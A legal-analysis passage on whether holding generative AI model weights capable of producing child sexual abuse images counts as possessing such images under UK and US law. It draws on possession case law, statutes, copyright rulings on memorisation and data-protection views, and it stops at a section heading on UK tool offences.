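# Whether AI model weights that can generate illegal content count as possessing it

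## What the law forbids people to possess, and what a model file holds

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that the law forbids because they show the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. In the United Kingdom, the United States and many other countries, it is a crime to make, share or merely possess such material. The ban on possession is hard to apply to generative image models, which produce pictures from written requests. Such a model consists mostly of a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and can be copied like any other file. Some models can produce CSAM, but the file may contain no such images and its owner may never have asked for one. Whether the owner already possesses something illegal depends on how criminal courts define possession and on what the file contains.

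### Possession

In the House of Lords in 1982, Lord Scarman called possession "a deceptively simple concept" and defined it as physical control or custody of a thing plus knowledge that one has it. His definition appears in the case digest *Porter, Regina v*. The English test for digital files comes from the Court of Appeal's *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018). Police had found an indecent video of a child in a password-protected area of the appellant's phone. He said that someone had sent it to him unasked over WhatsApp and that he had not watched it. The court upheld his conviction and set out two elements of possession. The images must be within the accused's custody or control, so that he can access them, and he must know that he has an image or a group of images. He does not have to know what they show, but ignorance of the content can form part of a defence that he has to prove.

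The court drew on older decisions about the limits of possession. In *Atkins* (2000), a computer had automatically saved images to a cache without its owner's knowledge, and the judges held that he could not possess images he did not know existed. In *Porter* (2006), the defendant had deleted his images and did not have the specialist software needed to recover them. The court in that case held that a person must be able to retrieve an image to possess it. *Cheung* (2009) concerned a bag of DVDs, eight of which contained extreme pornography. The prosecution had to prove that the defendant knew about the DVDs, but not that he knew what was on them.

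Someone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, knows that he has the file and can use it. Whether he possesses illegal images then depends mostly on whether the file counts as an image, but also on what he must know about it. The Court of Appeal described the required knowledge in two ways within a few lines, first as awareness of "a relevant digital file" that the accused can access, and then as knowledge that he has an image or images. The two wordings lead to the same result for a video on a phone, but not for weights. If weights did legally contain forbidden images, the first wording would catch everyone who had knowingly downloaded them and leave each to prove a defence, while the second would spare a person who took the file for ordinary software. The judges had no reason to choose between the wordings because the case was about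 WhatsApp videos. *Porter* adds a further difficulty, since a picture that the owner has no means of getting out of the weights is much like a deleted file that he cannot recover.

### Why merely holding an image is a crime

People may generally keep whatever they like to read or look at, including a fair amount of material that would be a crime to publish. Images of child sexual abuse are among the few exceptions. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects pornography in general, with two exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* (2008): obscenity and child pornography. English law also makes it an offence to possess extreme pornography or "paedophile manuals", which contain advice on abusing children sexually.

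Bans on possessing indecent photographs of children are justified first by the need to protect the child in the picture. Parliament passed the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, in the words of its long title, "to prevent the exploitation of children by making indecent photographs of them". At first it punished possession only where the holder meant to show or distribute the images; a ban on simple possession followed ten years later. Such bans rest on the reasoning that the photograph records a crime, that each new viewer adds to the injury, and that collectors create the demand that producers meet. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), when it upheld a state's ban on possession. The Crown Prosecution Service, in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, applies it even to its own prosecutors, who are to look at the images only when strictly necessary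 because viewing them otherwise "compounds the original offending".

These arguments all assume that a real child was involved. If a computer generated the image and no child took part, the case for banning possession needs other reasons, or evidence that real children are involved in some other way. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) tries to provide both. It reports that offenders use AI to produce new images of known victims, to sexualise photographs of children nobody has abused, and to blackmail children with fabricated pictures. These cases have identifiable victims, so the older arguments apply fairly easily. The paper also argues that synthetic material may normalise abuse and draw people into offending. These claims are less secure, because the paper presents them as risks and relies on industry and charity reports, news stories, and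 arguments that predate the current technology.

### The offences in the United Kingdom

Three statutes contain the main offences in England and Wales. Section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to take, make, distribute, show or advertise an indecent photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 160 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* covers simple possession, with a maximum of five years. A defendant charged under section 160 has a defence if he proves that he had a legitimate reason for possessing the image, that he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect it was indecent, or that he was sent it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

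Both offences cover pseudo-photographs, which are images, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appear to be photographs. Parliament added the term to the possession offence with effect from 1995, when the concern was crude digital montage, but the unaltered definition fits the output of a modern generator. The Crown Prosecution Service's test is whether the image, if printed, would look like a photograph.

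If it would not, section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* may apply. This offence covers drawings, cartoons, manga and visibly computer-generated pictures. It is narrower, because the image must be pornographic and obscene in character, and must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or portray one of a list of sexual acts. The Act expressly includes images of imaginary children and sets a maximum sentence of three years.

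There is some dispute about whether the photographic offences cover images of children who do not exist. Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025), a review by a child safety institute in Edinburgh, found that the law does not address the point and recommended an amendment. The 1978 Act indeed has no counterpart to the 2009 Act's words about imaginary children, but a court seems unlikely to exclude these images. Under section 7 of the 1978 Act, a pseudo-photograph shows a child if the *impression conveyed* is that the person shown is a child, and an image can convey that impression without depicting a real person. The review's findings about gaps in the law on non-realistic images are stronger. The law in England and Wales forbids possessing such images but not making them, and Scottish law, as of April 2025, forbade neither.

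English courts have read the word "make" to include opening an email attachment, downloading a picture and causing one to appear on a screen. On that reading, a person who asks a generator for an indecent pseudo-photograph and gets one has made it, whether or not he saves it. The law is harder to apply to a person who has the model file but has not yet generated a picture.

### The offences in the United States

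Federal law, in section 2256 of Title 18 of the United States Code, defines child pornography as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct where a real minor took part in its production, where a computer-generated image is indistinguishable from one of a real minor, or where someone has altered or created an image so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct. Section 2252A forbids people to knowingly possess, or knowingly access with intent to view, any material "that contains an image of child pornography". The maximum prison sentence is ordinarily ten years, or twenty if the image involves a child under twelve.

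That seems to cover photorealistic AI images completely, until one reaches the defences. A defendant charged with possession can prove that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. The defence is not open to him where the picture shows an identifiable child. So a realistic image of a child who does not exist falls inside the definition and then, quite often, out again by the side door. (Whether someone has "used" an actual minor when he generates a picture with a model trained on photographs of real children is a question those words leave open.)

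Prosecutors can also use Section 1466A in such cases, which is headed *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers depictions of any kind, including drawings and sculptures, whether or not the minor exists. The main test is obscenity, and simple possession is enough to violate the statute. The FBI could therefore warn the public in March 2024 that federal law prohibits possession of abuse images "including realistic computer-generated images".

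That statement is now too broad. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled in the case of Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors had charged with producing abuse images using Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator, and sending them to a minor. According to the summary in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court held that the possession offence in section 1466A was unconstitutional as applied to obscene virtual material in Anderegg's own home. It relied on two Supreme Court precedents: *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protects private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, in which the Court refused to treat virtual images as child pornography where no real child was involved. The ruling did not cover the production and distribution charges. It also does not flatly contradict *United States v.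 Eddie Seaton*, in which the Eighth Circuit had rejected a similar challenge from a man convicted over obscene anime images, because Seaton's offence under that section was receiving them. Even so, a person in Wisconsin may now keep at home some wholly synthetic images that are illegal to possess in England.

### What is in the file

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a computer adds random noise to a captioned picture and runs the result through a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions, to estimate the noise. It compares the estimate with the noise it added, then adjusts the numbers in the chain, called weights, to make the next estimate slightly better. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimize the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the added noise, x_t is the picture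 at noise level t, c is the caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate.

To produce a picture, the program starts from pure noise, like the static on an untuned television, with no original image underneath. As Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain, software breaks the user's prompt into small pieces called tokens, which training has tied to shapes, colours and textures in billions of captioned images. The network estimates which part of the static is noise given that prompt, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a clear picture remains. Different starting static gives a different picture for the same prompt.

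Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data to specialise a model in, for example, one painter's style or one person's dog. It can change every weight. An adapter, usually of a kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), gets a similar effect with a much smaller file. Suppose one layer of the model is a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. The adapter leaves W unchanged and stores two smaller tables, B of 1,000 by 8 and A of 8 by 1,000, and the program uses W + BA in place of W. The adapter stores 16,000 numbers for a layer that has a million. An adapter produces nothing without the base model, and the base model may be unable to draw the particular subject without the adapter, so the capability comes from the two together. Offenders have adopted these methods. The Home Office reports in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British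 charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a page linking to specialised models with the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Every digital image needs a program to make it visible. A text editor shows gibberish for a JPEG photograph, just as it does for a weights file, so needing software doesn't distinguish the two. But a JPEG determines one picture, which any suitable image viewer will display. An image viewer will reject a weights file, which doesn't determine a picture until someone supplies a prompt and some noise, and no entry or region in the file corresponds to any one output.

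Having the capability to produce content is different from containing it. A pocket calculator can display 7,919 without having that number stored, but if its owner has saved the number with the memory key, it has both the capability and the content. Model weights can also have both, because models sometimes memorise a training picture closely enough to reproduce it. But a model can be capable of generating abuse images with none in its training data, by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. Ó Ciardha and colleagues count this as a danger that developers have to guard against separately, after they have cleaned their data.

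The image offences apply to content. When the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law, the Home Office's position was that AI abuse images were already illegal to make, possess and distribute, but that the models offenders had fine-tuned to produce them were not illegal. People disagree about whether this gap in the law existed and how to fill it. Some argue that the weights contain the material, because both countries' definitions extend to stored data "capable of conversion" into an image, so whoever holds the file holds the images. Others reply that weights record patterns learned from pictures, not the pictures themselves, so holding them is not possession of anything the image offences cover. A third view is that a legislature can ban the file whatever it contains, as it bans other instruments of crime. The United Kingdom did this in 2026 with its offence for "CSA image-generators".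 A fourth view is that the law should not restrict what models can do, and should instead punish people for the images they make, keep and share, and for what they do to children.

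## The view that weights can contain the forbidden material

For about thirty years, British and American law has treated some computer files as pictures, even though nobody can see a picture by looking at the stored data. People who think that weights can contain illegal images argue that if a JPEG is legally a photograph, a file's format cannot settle the matter. For them, the test is whether running the right program produces a picture, as it does with some weights.

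### "Capable of conversion"

Section 7 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* defines a photograph to include "data stored on a computer disc or by other electronic means" that "is capable of conversion into a photograph". The section applies the same test to pseudo-photographs, and in 2008 Parliament extended it to tracings and other images derived from photographs. The American definition of a "visual depiction", in section 2256(5) of Title 18, includes undeveloped film, videotape and "data stored on computer disk or by electronic means" that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress added the wording on stored data in 1996, according to the amendment notes on govinfo, and in 2008 it added transmitted data, "whether or not stored in a permanent format". The obscenity offence in section 1466A has nearly identical wording in the United States Code (2010).

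This language fits the view well because it requires only that conversion be possible, whether or not anyone has ever opened the file, and it specifies no format or method. The mention of undeveloped film also helps. Exposed film shows nothing until someone develops it with chemicals, but Congress evidently thought the picture was already there.

English judges reached a similar result in *R v Fellows and Arnold* (1996) without relying on the British wording about convertible data. Goldberg (1996), in *Data stored in computer are "photographs"*, recounts that a computer specialist at the University of Birmingham had used his employer's machine to store indecent pictures of children as data. The Independent reported that police arrested him in April 1994, ten months before that wording came into force, so the Court of Appeal had to work with the Act's reference to "a copy" of an indecent photograph.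 According to the summary in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *R v Bowden* (1999), the judges accepted that a computer disc is not a photograph, but this one held data that software could turn into a print "exactly reproducing the original photograph". The Act did not restrict the nature of a copy, so the data were the original photograph "in another form". The judges added that the definitions were wide enough to cover technology that Parliament had not anticipated.

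That reasoning did not depend on how the disc stored the picture, but it did rely on the data having been derived from an original photograph and on the print matching that photograph exactly.

*Bowden* is also one of the decisions that treat downloading a picture as making it. The judges reasoned that the Act is concerned with the spread of such images as well as their creation. If a weights file did contain an indecent photograph, everyone who downloaded it would be making another copy, and at least those who knew what the file held would face the heavier of the two maximum sentences.

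### Whether prompting a model is conversion

Weights are stored data, so the only doubtful part of the definition is whether they can be converted into an image. This is doubtful because generating an image from weights requires a prompt and starting noise, while displaying a JPEG requires neither.

The noise is less of a problem than it seems, because image-generating software usually computes it from a short number called a seed. The same weights, prompt, seed and settings will ordinarily produce the same picture again. Someone who had the weights and a note of the prompt and seed could therefore produce that picture at any time, much as they could open a locked file with its password.

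Unlike a password, though, a prompt might contribute to the picture. The law needs some limit on this, because with the right extra input anyone can convert any file into any picture. For example, a recording of birdsong, r, and a photograph, p, of the same length can both be treated as lists of numbers. Subtracting the recording from the photograph gives a key, k = p − r, and adding that key to the recording produces the photograph, since r + k = p. The recording was never a photograph, because the picture came in with the key. So "capable of conversion" has to mean that the stored data supply the picture and the user's input only unlocks or selects it.

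Comparing amounts of information gives a very rough estimate of how much of an image came from the user and how much from the weights. A twenty-word prompt and a seed carry a few hundred bits, while an ordinary compressed photograph takes up several hundred thousand. If a short caption produces a near-exact copy of a particular existing photograph, the picture must have come from the weights, because the user's request contained too little information to specify it.

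Some people will go further and conclude that weights contain everything they can produce, since even an entirely new picture comes from the same few hundred bits. The best textual support for this broader view is the rule on pseudo-photographs. A pseudo-photograph needs no original, and data that can be converted into an indecent pseudo-photograph count as one. Read literally, the rule would cover any weights that can produce such an image, even if the training data never included an illegal picture.

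This view is too broad, because every general image model able to combine the relevant concepts would be contraband, along with every computer that held a copy. A few hundred bits can encode more different requests than the Earth has atoms, and almost none of the resulting pictures exist in any sense until someone asks for them. The broad view is also hard to reconcile with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act's new offence covers things made or adapted for creating "CSA images", and uses the 1978 Act's definition of those images, presumably including the clause about convertible data. If weights that could generate an indecent pseudo-photograph already counted as one, making them would already carry a maximum of ten years, and Parliament would have created a new offence for it with a maximum of five. A later statute does not conclusively settle what an earlier one means, but courts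 are reluctant to assume that Parliament created a pointless offence.

A narrower version of the view avoids these problems. On this version, weights contain only the training images that the model has memorised, not new images that it could generate.

### The argument from copyright

Copyright lawyers have worked out the narrow version in the most detail, because they face the same question about novels, songs and photographs. In *The Files are in the Computer*, the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. They call it extraction when a user deliberately obtains such a copy, and regurgitation when the model produces one, whatever the user intended.

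They argue that both are symptoms of memorisation, which happens during training. The copy is then in the model whether or not anyone asks for it, so a developer cannot blame the users who extract it. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies any programme equally well. A model is much better at producing some outputs than others because of what its developers trained it on. Whether memorised material reaches users depends on the system around the model, which may include filters. This matters a good deal for possession, because a company can block an output on its own website without changing what the weights contain, and somebody who downloads the bare weights gets none of the company's filters.

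The Munich Regional Court accepted much of this on 11 November 2025 in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over lyrics by nine German authors, as Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports. Its evidence was that OpenAI's models repeatedly answered simple prompts with identical or nearly identical lyrics. The judges concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied", in the translation in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. For the purposes of copyright, they held, "it can be left open how memorisation works in detail". They counted lyrics stored as probability values as a reproduction because European law covers reproduction in any form. In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion in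 *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

The Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno that Conventus Law describes. Suno argued that its parameters held only mathematical patterns and had no room for even one per cent of the training data. The judges replied that GEMA claimed only that the model had stored six songs. Research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training set, and a hit song may appear very often. GEMA's prompts had given the lyrics, a style and the title, but nothing about the melody. The same lyrics can be set to many tunes, so when the output had the original melody, that melody must have come from the model.

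The judges drew a legal distinction that parallels the earlier estimate about prompts and photographs. They separated open-ended prompts, which leave the contested content to the model, from steering prompts, which push it towards a particular result. They also relaxed the standard of their earlier judgment, which had described the lyrics as taken over completely. Suno's training process discards fine detail, as MP3 compression does, and the chamber held that what a model takes over matters more than how much. The judges answered the complaint that nobody could point to where a song was stored by saying that a progressively stored JPEG also scatters its information.

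GEMA had repeated some identical prompts as many as 176 times before a matching song appeared, so the judges rejected its claim that Suno had made the works available to the public at times of the public's choosing. They still found that the model contained the works. Criminal possession also depends on access, so a defendant might argue that he does not control a picture that he would see only once in 176 attempts. That defence would be weak if he had the weights at home and could leave the program running overnight.

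It is unclear how far other courts will follow the Munich chamber. Both Munich judgments are first-instance decisions, and the Suno judgment was open to appeal when it was given. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, most scholars agree with the chamber that memorisation is reproduction, but a minority disagrees because one cannot identify particular works among the parameters. No American court has decided whether a model is itself a copy. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that American courts will find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, though they do not much like this result as policy. (Cooper also co-wrote *The Files are in the Computer*, and Lemley has represented AI companies, including Stability AI.) Such a test would give a possession offence a sensible boundary,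 since it depends on what an ordinary holder could get out of the file rather than what a laboratory might recover.

The European Court of Justice may leave this point undecided in its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, which concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim over Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026) gave the court his advisory opinion on 3 November 2026. The part he considered relevant to the dispute concerns the chatbot's outputs when it retrieves news articles from the web and answers questions from them. He advised the court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discusses the trained model itself among these hypothetical matters, and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. The court had not ruled by late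 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

### From a copyright claim to a criminal charge

The obvious objection is that this reasoning does not carry over to criminal law. GEMA named six songs, which the judges could compare with the outputs. A prosecutor who says that a model contains illegal images but cannot say which ones has nothing to compare. The rules of proof also differ. The Munich chamber refused to appoint an expert partly because Suno had offered no alternative explanation for the resemblance. In a criminal trial, the defendant need not explain anything, and the prosecution would have to exclude chance and steering beyond reasonable doubt. The chamber also did not require Suno to know which songs its model had memorised, whereas a possession charge depends on what the accused knew. Finally, under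 an old principle that counsel relied on in *Bowden*, courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly.

Supporters of the view have a fair answer to most of these objections. Police forces and charities keep catalogues of known abuse images, so there will sometimes be an original for comparison. The criminal law's phrase "capable of conversion" is about as broad as copyright law's "in any form". In *Bowden* the judges declined to read the 1978 Act narrowly because they found it clear, although a court could less easily find it clear about weights. Knowledge and the burden of proof determine whether someone is guilty, not what the file contains. A man who has no idea that there is an indecent photograph on his second-hand hard disk commits no offence, but the photograph is still on the disk.

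The claim that weights contain abuse material holds up only in a much narrower form. The prosecution would have to prove that a known picture was in the training data, that the model reproduces it almost intact from a prompt that does not describe it in detail, and that the defendant had the required knowledge. Few people who download a general image model could be guilty on that basis.

Their position might change suddenly, however, if researchers announced that a popular model reproduced a known abuse photograph. Everyone with a copy who heard the news would then have cause to suspect what the file contained, and those who kept it would lose the statutory defence for people without such cause. This result is not absurd, because the owner of the second-hand disk would be in the same position if someone told him what was on it. But a popular model has many owners, most of whom want it for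 other purposes.

### Instructions

The argument looks different when the forbidden content is text. Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* widens the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to include items that contain guidance about creating CSA images. Section 76 adds an equivalent offence for Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The Scottish offence also covers guidance on how to commit the new image-generator offence, and it defines an item to include "anything in which information of any description is recorded". Neither section was in force in late August 2026.

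A language model's weights are plausibly an item on that definition, since training records information in them. Whether they *contain* guidance is a harder question, but the view is easier to defend for text than for images. A picture is a particular thing, and a model that has learned what beaches look like from thousands of holiday photographs need not have stored any of them. Guidance, however, remains the same guidance when it is reworded. A model that has learned how to bake bread from thousands of recipes, and explains it in new sentences each time, does seem to hold guidance about baking bread, even if it cannot recite a single recipe. So for text, supporters of the view do not have to prove memorisation. The reply that a model holds "only learned patterns" is also weaker for text, since a learned pattern may be exactly the information that Parliament wanted to keep from people.

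Still, an item that contains guidance differs from one that a person could use to work it out. An anatomy textbook contains many facts that a violent person might use, but nobody would call it a guide to violence. A general language model falls somewhere between a textbook and an instruction manual. Its training data may include no such instructions, yet it may be able to assemble them from harmless facts when asked. Developers usually train these models to refuse, which makes the instructions harder to obtain but does not necessarily remove the information.

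The Scottish defences would protect most owners. One covers people who have a legitimate reason for having the item, and the other covers people who had not read the guidance in it and had no reason to suspect it was there. Someone who keeps a language model to write code and has never asked it about abuse would seem to qualify for both. A safety researcher who has read that the model will answer questions about abuse could rely only on the first.

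Terrorism law offers a precedent for deciding which items count. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess a document or record, including an electronic one, that contains information likely to be useful to a person preparing an act of terrorism. Read literally, this would cover a road atlas, but in *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords held that Parliament could not have meant to criminalise information with everyday uses just because a terrorist could also use it. Nearly any capable language model contains something a terrorist would find useful, so without that limit section 58 might already make it illegal to own most of them without a reasonable excuse. The abuse offence is already narrower, because the guidance has to be *about* abusing children or creating the images. If courts applied a similar limit to it, the offence could cover a model that somebody had specialised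 on such guidance without covering general assistants.

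## The view that weights hold learned patterns and no images

People who deny that weights contain pictures point out that each training picture changes the weights only slightly, and that others in the same batch may push the same weights in other directions. The changes that last are mostly those that many pictures produce. The model therefore learns regularities, such as how shadows fall across a face or what usually surrounds a boat, and has no stored photograph of a boat to use when it draws one. Both sides accepted a similar account in the High Court case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), which produced the first British judgment on generative AI and copyright.

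Evidence in the case about file sizes also supports the view. Professor Brox, an expert witness, pointed out that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. LAION-5B lists about 5.85 billion pictures, which leaves fewer than five bits of weights for each, compared with the eight bits that a single letter of ordinary text takes.

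So the weights cannot store most of the training pictures, but they could store some, since a file of that size has room for nearly 70,000 photographs of 50 kilobytes each. The technical primer that the parties agreed for the trial accepts that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual pictures. This probably happens because the training data included many duplicates. Similarly, nobody can work out one pupil's height from the average of thirty pupils, but if the teacher entered the same girl's height thirty times, the average would be her height.

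### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of scraping millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Before the trial ended, Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and Stability had blocked the prompts that allegedly produced infringing pictures. The remaining copyright claim was about the weights, which people in Britain had downloaded many times, "perhaps running into millions".

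The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids businesses from importing or distributing an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27, an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". Getty argued that Stability had copied its photographs onto servers to make the weights, and that this made the weights an infringing copy whether or not they had ever held a photograph. Stability replied that an article must be a physical object, and that it cannot be an infringing copy unless it is a copy.

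Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that an "article" must be tangible. The Act counts storing a work electronically "in any medium" as copying it, and she could not see why Parliament would protect authors against copies on a disk but not copies in the cloud. She also rejected the argument that nobody can import or possess something intangible, at least for the purposes of this Act. A defendant in a criminal case would therefore gain little by arguing that weights are mere information, especially as the *Protection of Children Act 1978* expressly covers stored data. Getty accepted, and the judge found, that people who used the model through Stability's website never received a copy of it. On that reasoning, a possession offence would apply to people who have the file, not to customers of a hosted service.

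She agreed with Stability, however, that an infringing copy must be a copy. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball* (2004), the court had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. An article therefore need not keep the copy, but it must have contained one at some point. She found in paragraph 600 that Stable Diffusion had never contained one, and that its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

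That sentence is the best judicial support the view has, but nobody at the trial argued that the model stored Getty's photographs, and the judge recorded that there was no evidence of it having memorised any of them. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, mentions that Getty had trouble proving whether the weights had ever stored its works. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to ones in its training data. The judge therefore ruled only on a model that stores none of the claimant's pictures, and left open whether models ever store pictures. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the claimant did have evidence of memorised works, which largely explains why courts in Munich and London reached opposite results within a week of each other.

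The judgment also depended on the meaning of "copy", which matters less in criminal law because a pseudo-photograph need not be a copy of anything. A prosecutor could accept paragraph 600 in full and still make the broad argument about "capable of conversion", though that argument has the problems described earlier.

### The appeal

The High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, calling the issue a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, doubts that the question was purely one of law, pointing out that the result at trial had depended on complicated findings of fact and on Getty's concessions.

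Popple and Acton (2026) list eight grounds of appeal, most of them versions of Getty's complaint that the judge added a requirement to section 27. Getty says the section defines an infringing copy by how somebody made it, but the judge also required the thing made to be a copy itself. Getty also says that "making" the model should include training the weights, whereas the judge confined it to producing the file that records them. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI* reports that Getty does not appear to dispute that the model contains none of its works. Getty probably could not dispute this, because it never argued otherwise.

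Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. Popple and Acton estimate that judgments usually follow within a month or two of a hearing, so this one may come around the turn of the year.

If Getty wins, weights trained abroad on unlicensed works could be an infringing copy in Britain even if they stored none of those works, as CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. That would matter a great deal to AI companies but much less to someone accused of possessing illegal images, because the image offences have no equivalent of section 27. Using illegal pictures to make a file does not by itself make the file an indecent image. Stability might instead win on the ground that an article must be tangible, but that would not help a defendant either, given the 1978 Act's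 wording on stored data. Whatever the result, the appeal will not decide whether a model that has memorised an abuse photograph contains it.

### The Hamburg paper

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had put forward a similar view in July 2024. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argued that a language model trained on people's names and histories does not store them. Regulators need to know whether it does because European law gives people rights over personal data about them, including a right to have it erased.

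Language models split text into tokens, as image generators do with prompts, so a surname like Featherstone might become "Feather" and "stone". Training then adjusts numbers that record how tokens relate to one another. The Commissioner reasoned that neither the tokens nor these relations identify anybody, whereas an internet address or a vehicle's identification number can point to a particular person. When a model writes somebody's name, it assembles the name from fragments according to their probability. The Commissioner acknowledged that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but argued that a name in an output does not prove that the model stored it, and that information is not personal data if extracting it takes disproportionate effort.

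On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. Nor does it become unlawful for others to use a model because its developer broke the law in training it. The High Court later took much the same position in *Getty*, when it treated the copying of photographs during training as irrelevant to what the finished weights were.

The point about fragments would also imply that a digital photograph contains no image, since it consists of numbers that mean nothing separately. A name split into two tokens is still a name if the model reliably puts it back together. The point about effort is better, and it resembles the English rule that nobody possesses a deleted image he cannot retrieve. But whether it holds depends on the model and the item, so it cannot support a general claim that language models store no personal data. The European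 Data Protection Board declined to adopt such a general rule in December 2024 and told regulators to examine models case by case.

### Reading criminal statutes narrowly

The patterns view has an argument in criminal law that it lacks in copyright law. People are entitled to know in advance what may send them to prison, so courts should resolve real doubt about the scope of an offence in the defendant's favour. The House of Lords insisted in *R v Rimmington* (2005) that offences be clearly defined, and American courts apply a similar principle, the rule of lenity. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard was convicted under a statute against destroying any "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, even though fish are tangible. Four of the five justices in the majority read the phrase, in a law prompted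 by financial fraud, as covering only objects used to record or preserve information, and they cited lenity in support.

A court might treat the phrase "capable of conversion into a photograph" similarly. Parliament added those words when a stored picture was a scan or a digital montage, with one file for each image. The judge in *Getty* quoted Lord Wilberforce's guidance on applying old statutes to new inventions. Under that guidance, courts may extend the words to new facts of the same kind, but should be much less willing to do so where the subject is "different in kind or dimension", and they "cannot fill gaps". A defence lawyer would argue that a file that can produce any number of pictures differs in kind from one that stores a single picture.

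The argument from lenity is good for images that the model would have to compose but poor for a memorised photograph, because the statutory words comfortably cover the photograph and lenity applies only where there is doubt. English judges have also not been especially cautious with the 1978 Act, as their broad reading of "make" shows.

### If capability were content

The other general argument is about what would follow if a model legally contained everything it could produce. English prosecutors normally specify how many indecent images a defendant had and how serious they were, and courts sentence partly on that basis. The owner of a capable image model would possess an unlimited number of images in every category of seriousness. An illustrator who downloaded the model to draw book covers would possess the same images as a man who downloaded it to produce abuse images. Nobody would have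 seen or chosen any of these images, and no child would have posed for them.

If the ability to generate illegal images counted as possessing them, the requirement of knowledge would do little to limit liability. Anyone who had a general image model and understood what it can do would knowingly possess illegal images, while someone who had no idea how such models work might be innocent. Safety researchers who had read the most about the problem would be among the most clearly guilty.

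The ability to produce an image is also far too common to count as containing it. A program of a few lines can step through every possible arrangement of colours on a grid of 512 by 512 dots. Given enough time (vastly more than the age of the universe), it would display every photograph that could fit on the grid, yet nobody would say that the program contains them. Image models differ in that they produce the requested picture in seconds, which may be a good reason to regulate them. But a test for possession based on speed would still cover the illustrator, whose model is as fast as everyone else's.

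The argument is much weaker against a model that reproduces one known image on request. Suppose a short caption reliably produces a nearly intact copy of a particular photograph from the training data. There is then one image to count, the child in it is a real person, and anyone who learns this knows something specific about the file, not just a general fact about image generators. A court could hold that the file contains that photograph without holding that it contains anything else.

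An engineer could train a small network on a single holiday photograph until it returns that photograph whatever anyone types. Its weights would come from ordinary training and be as unreadable as any others, but they would still store the photograph, though inefficiently. Anyone who says that every weights file holds only learned patterns has to say the same of this one, and I doubt many people would accept that.

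The view still holds if it is limited to pictures that a model composes and training pictures that left only a faint trace in the weights. Cases of partial memorisation are harder. The experts in *Getty* agreed that Stable Diffusion can also produce images derived "in part" from a training picture, and a model might return a known photograph with a different background, or only once in several thousand attempts. Such an output could easily be an illegal pseudo-photograph once generated. It is much less clear whether the weights already held it, and on a criminal charge that doubt should favour the defendant.

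## The view that weights are a tool: the United Kingdom's offences

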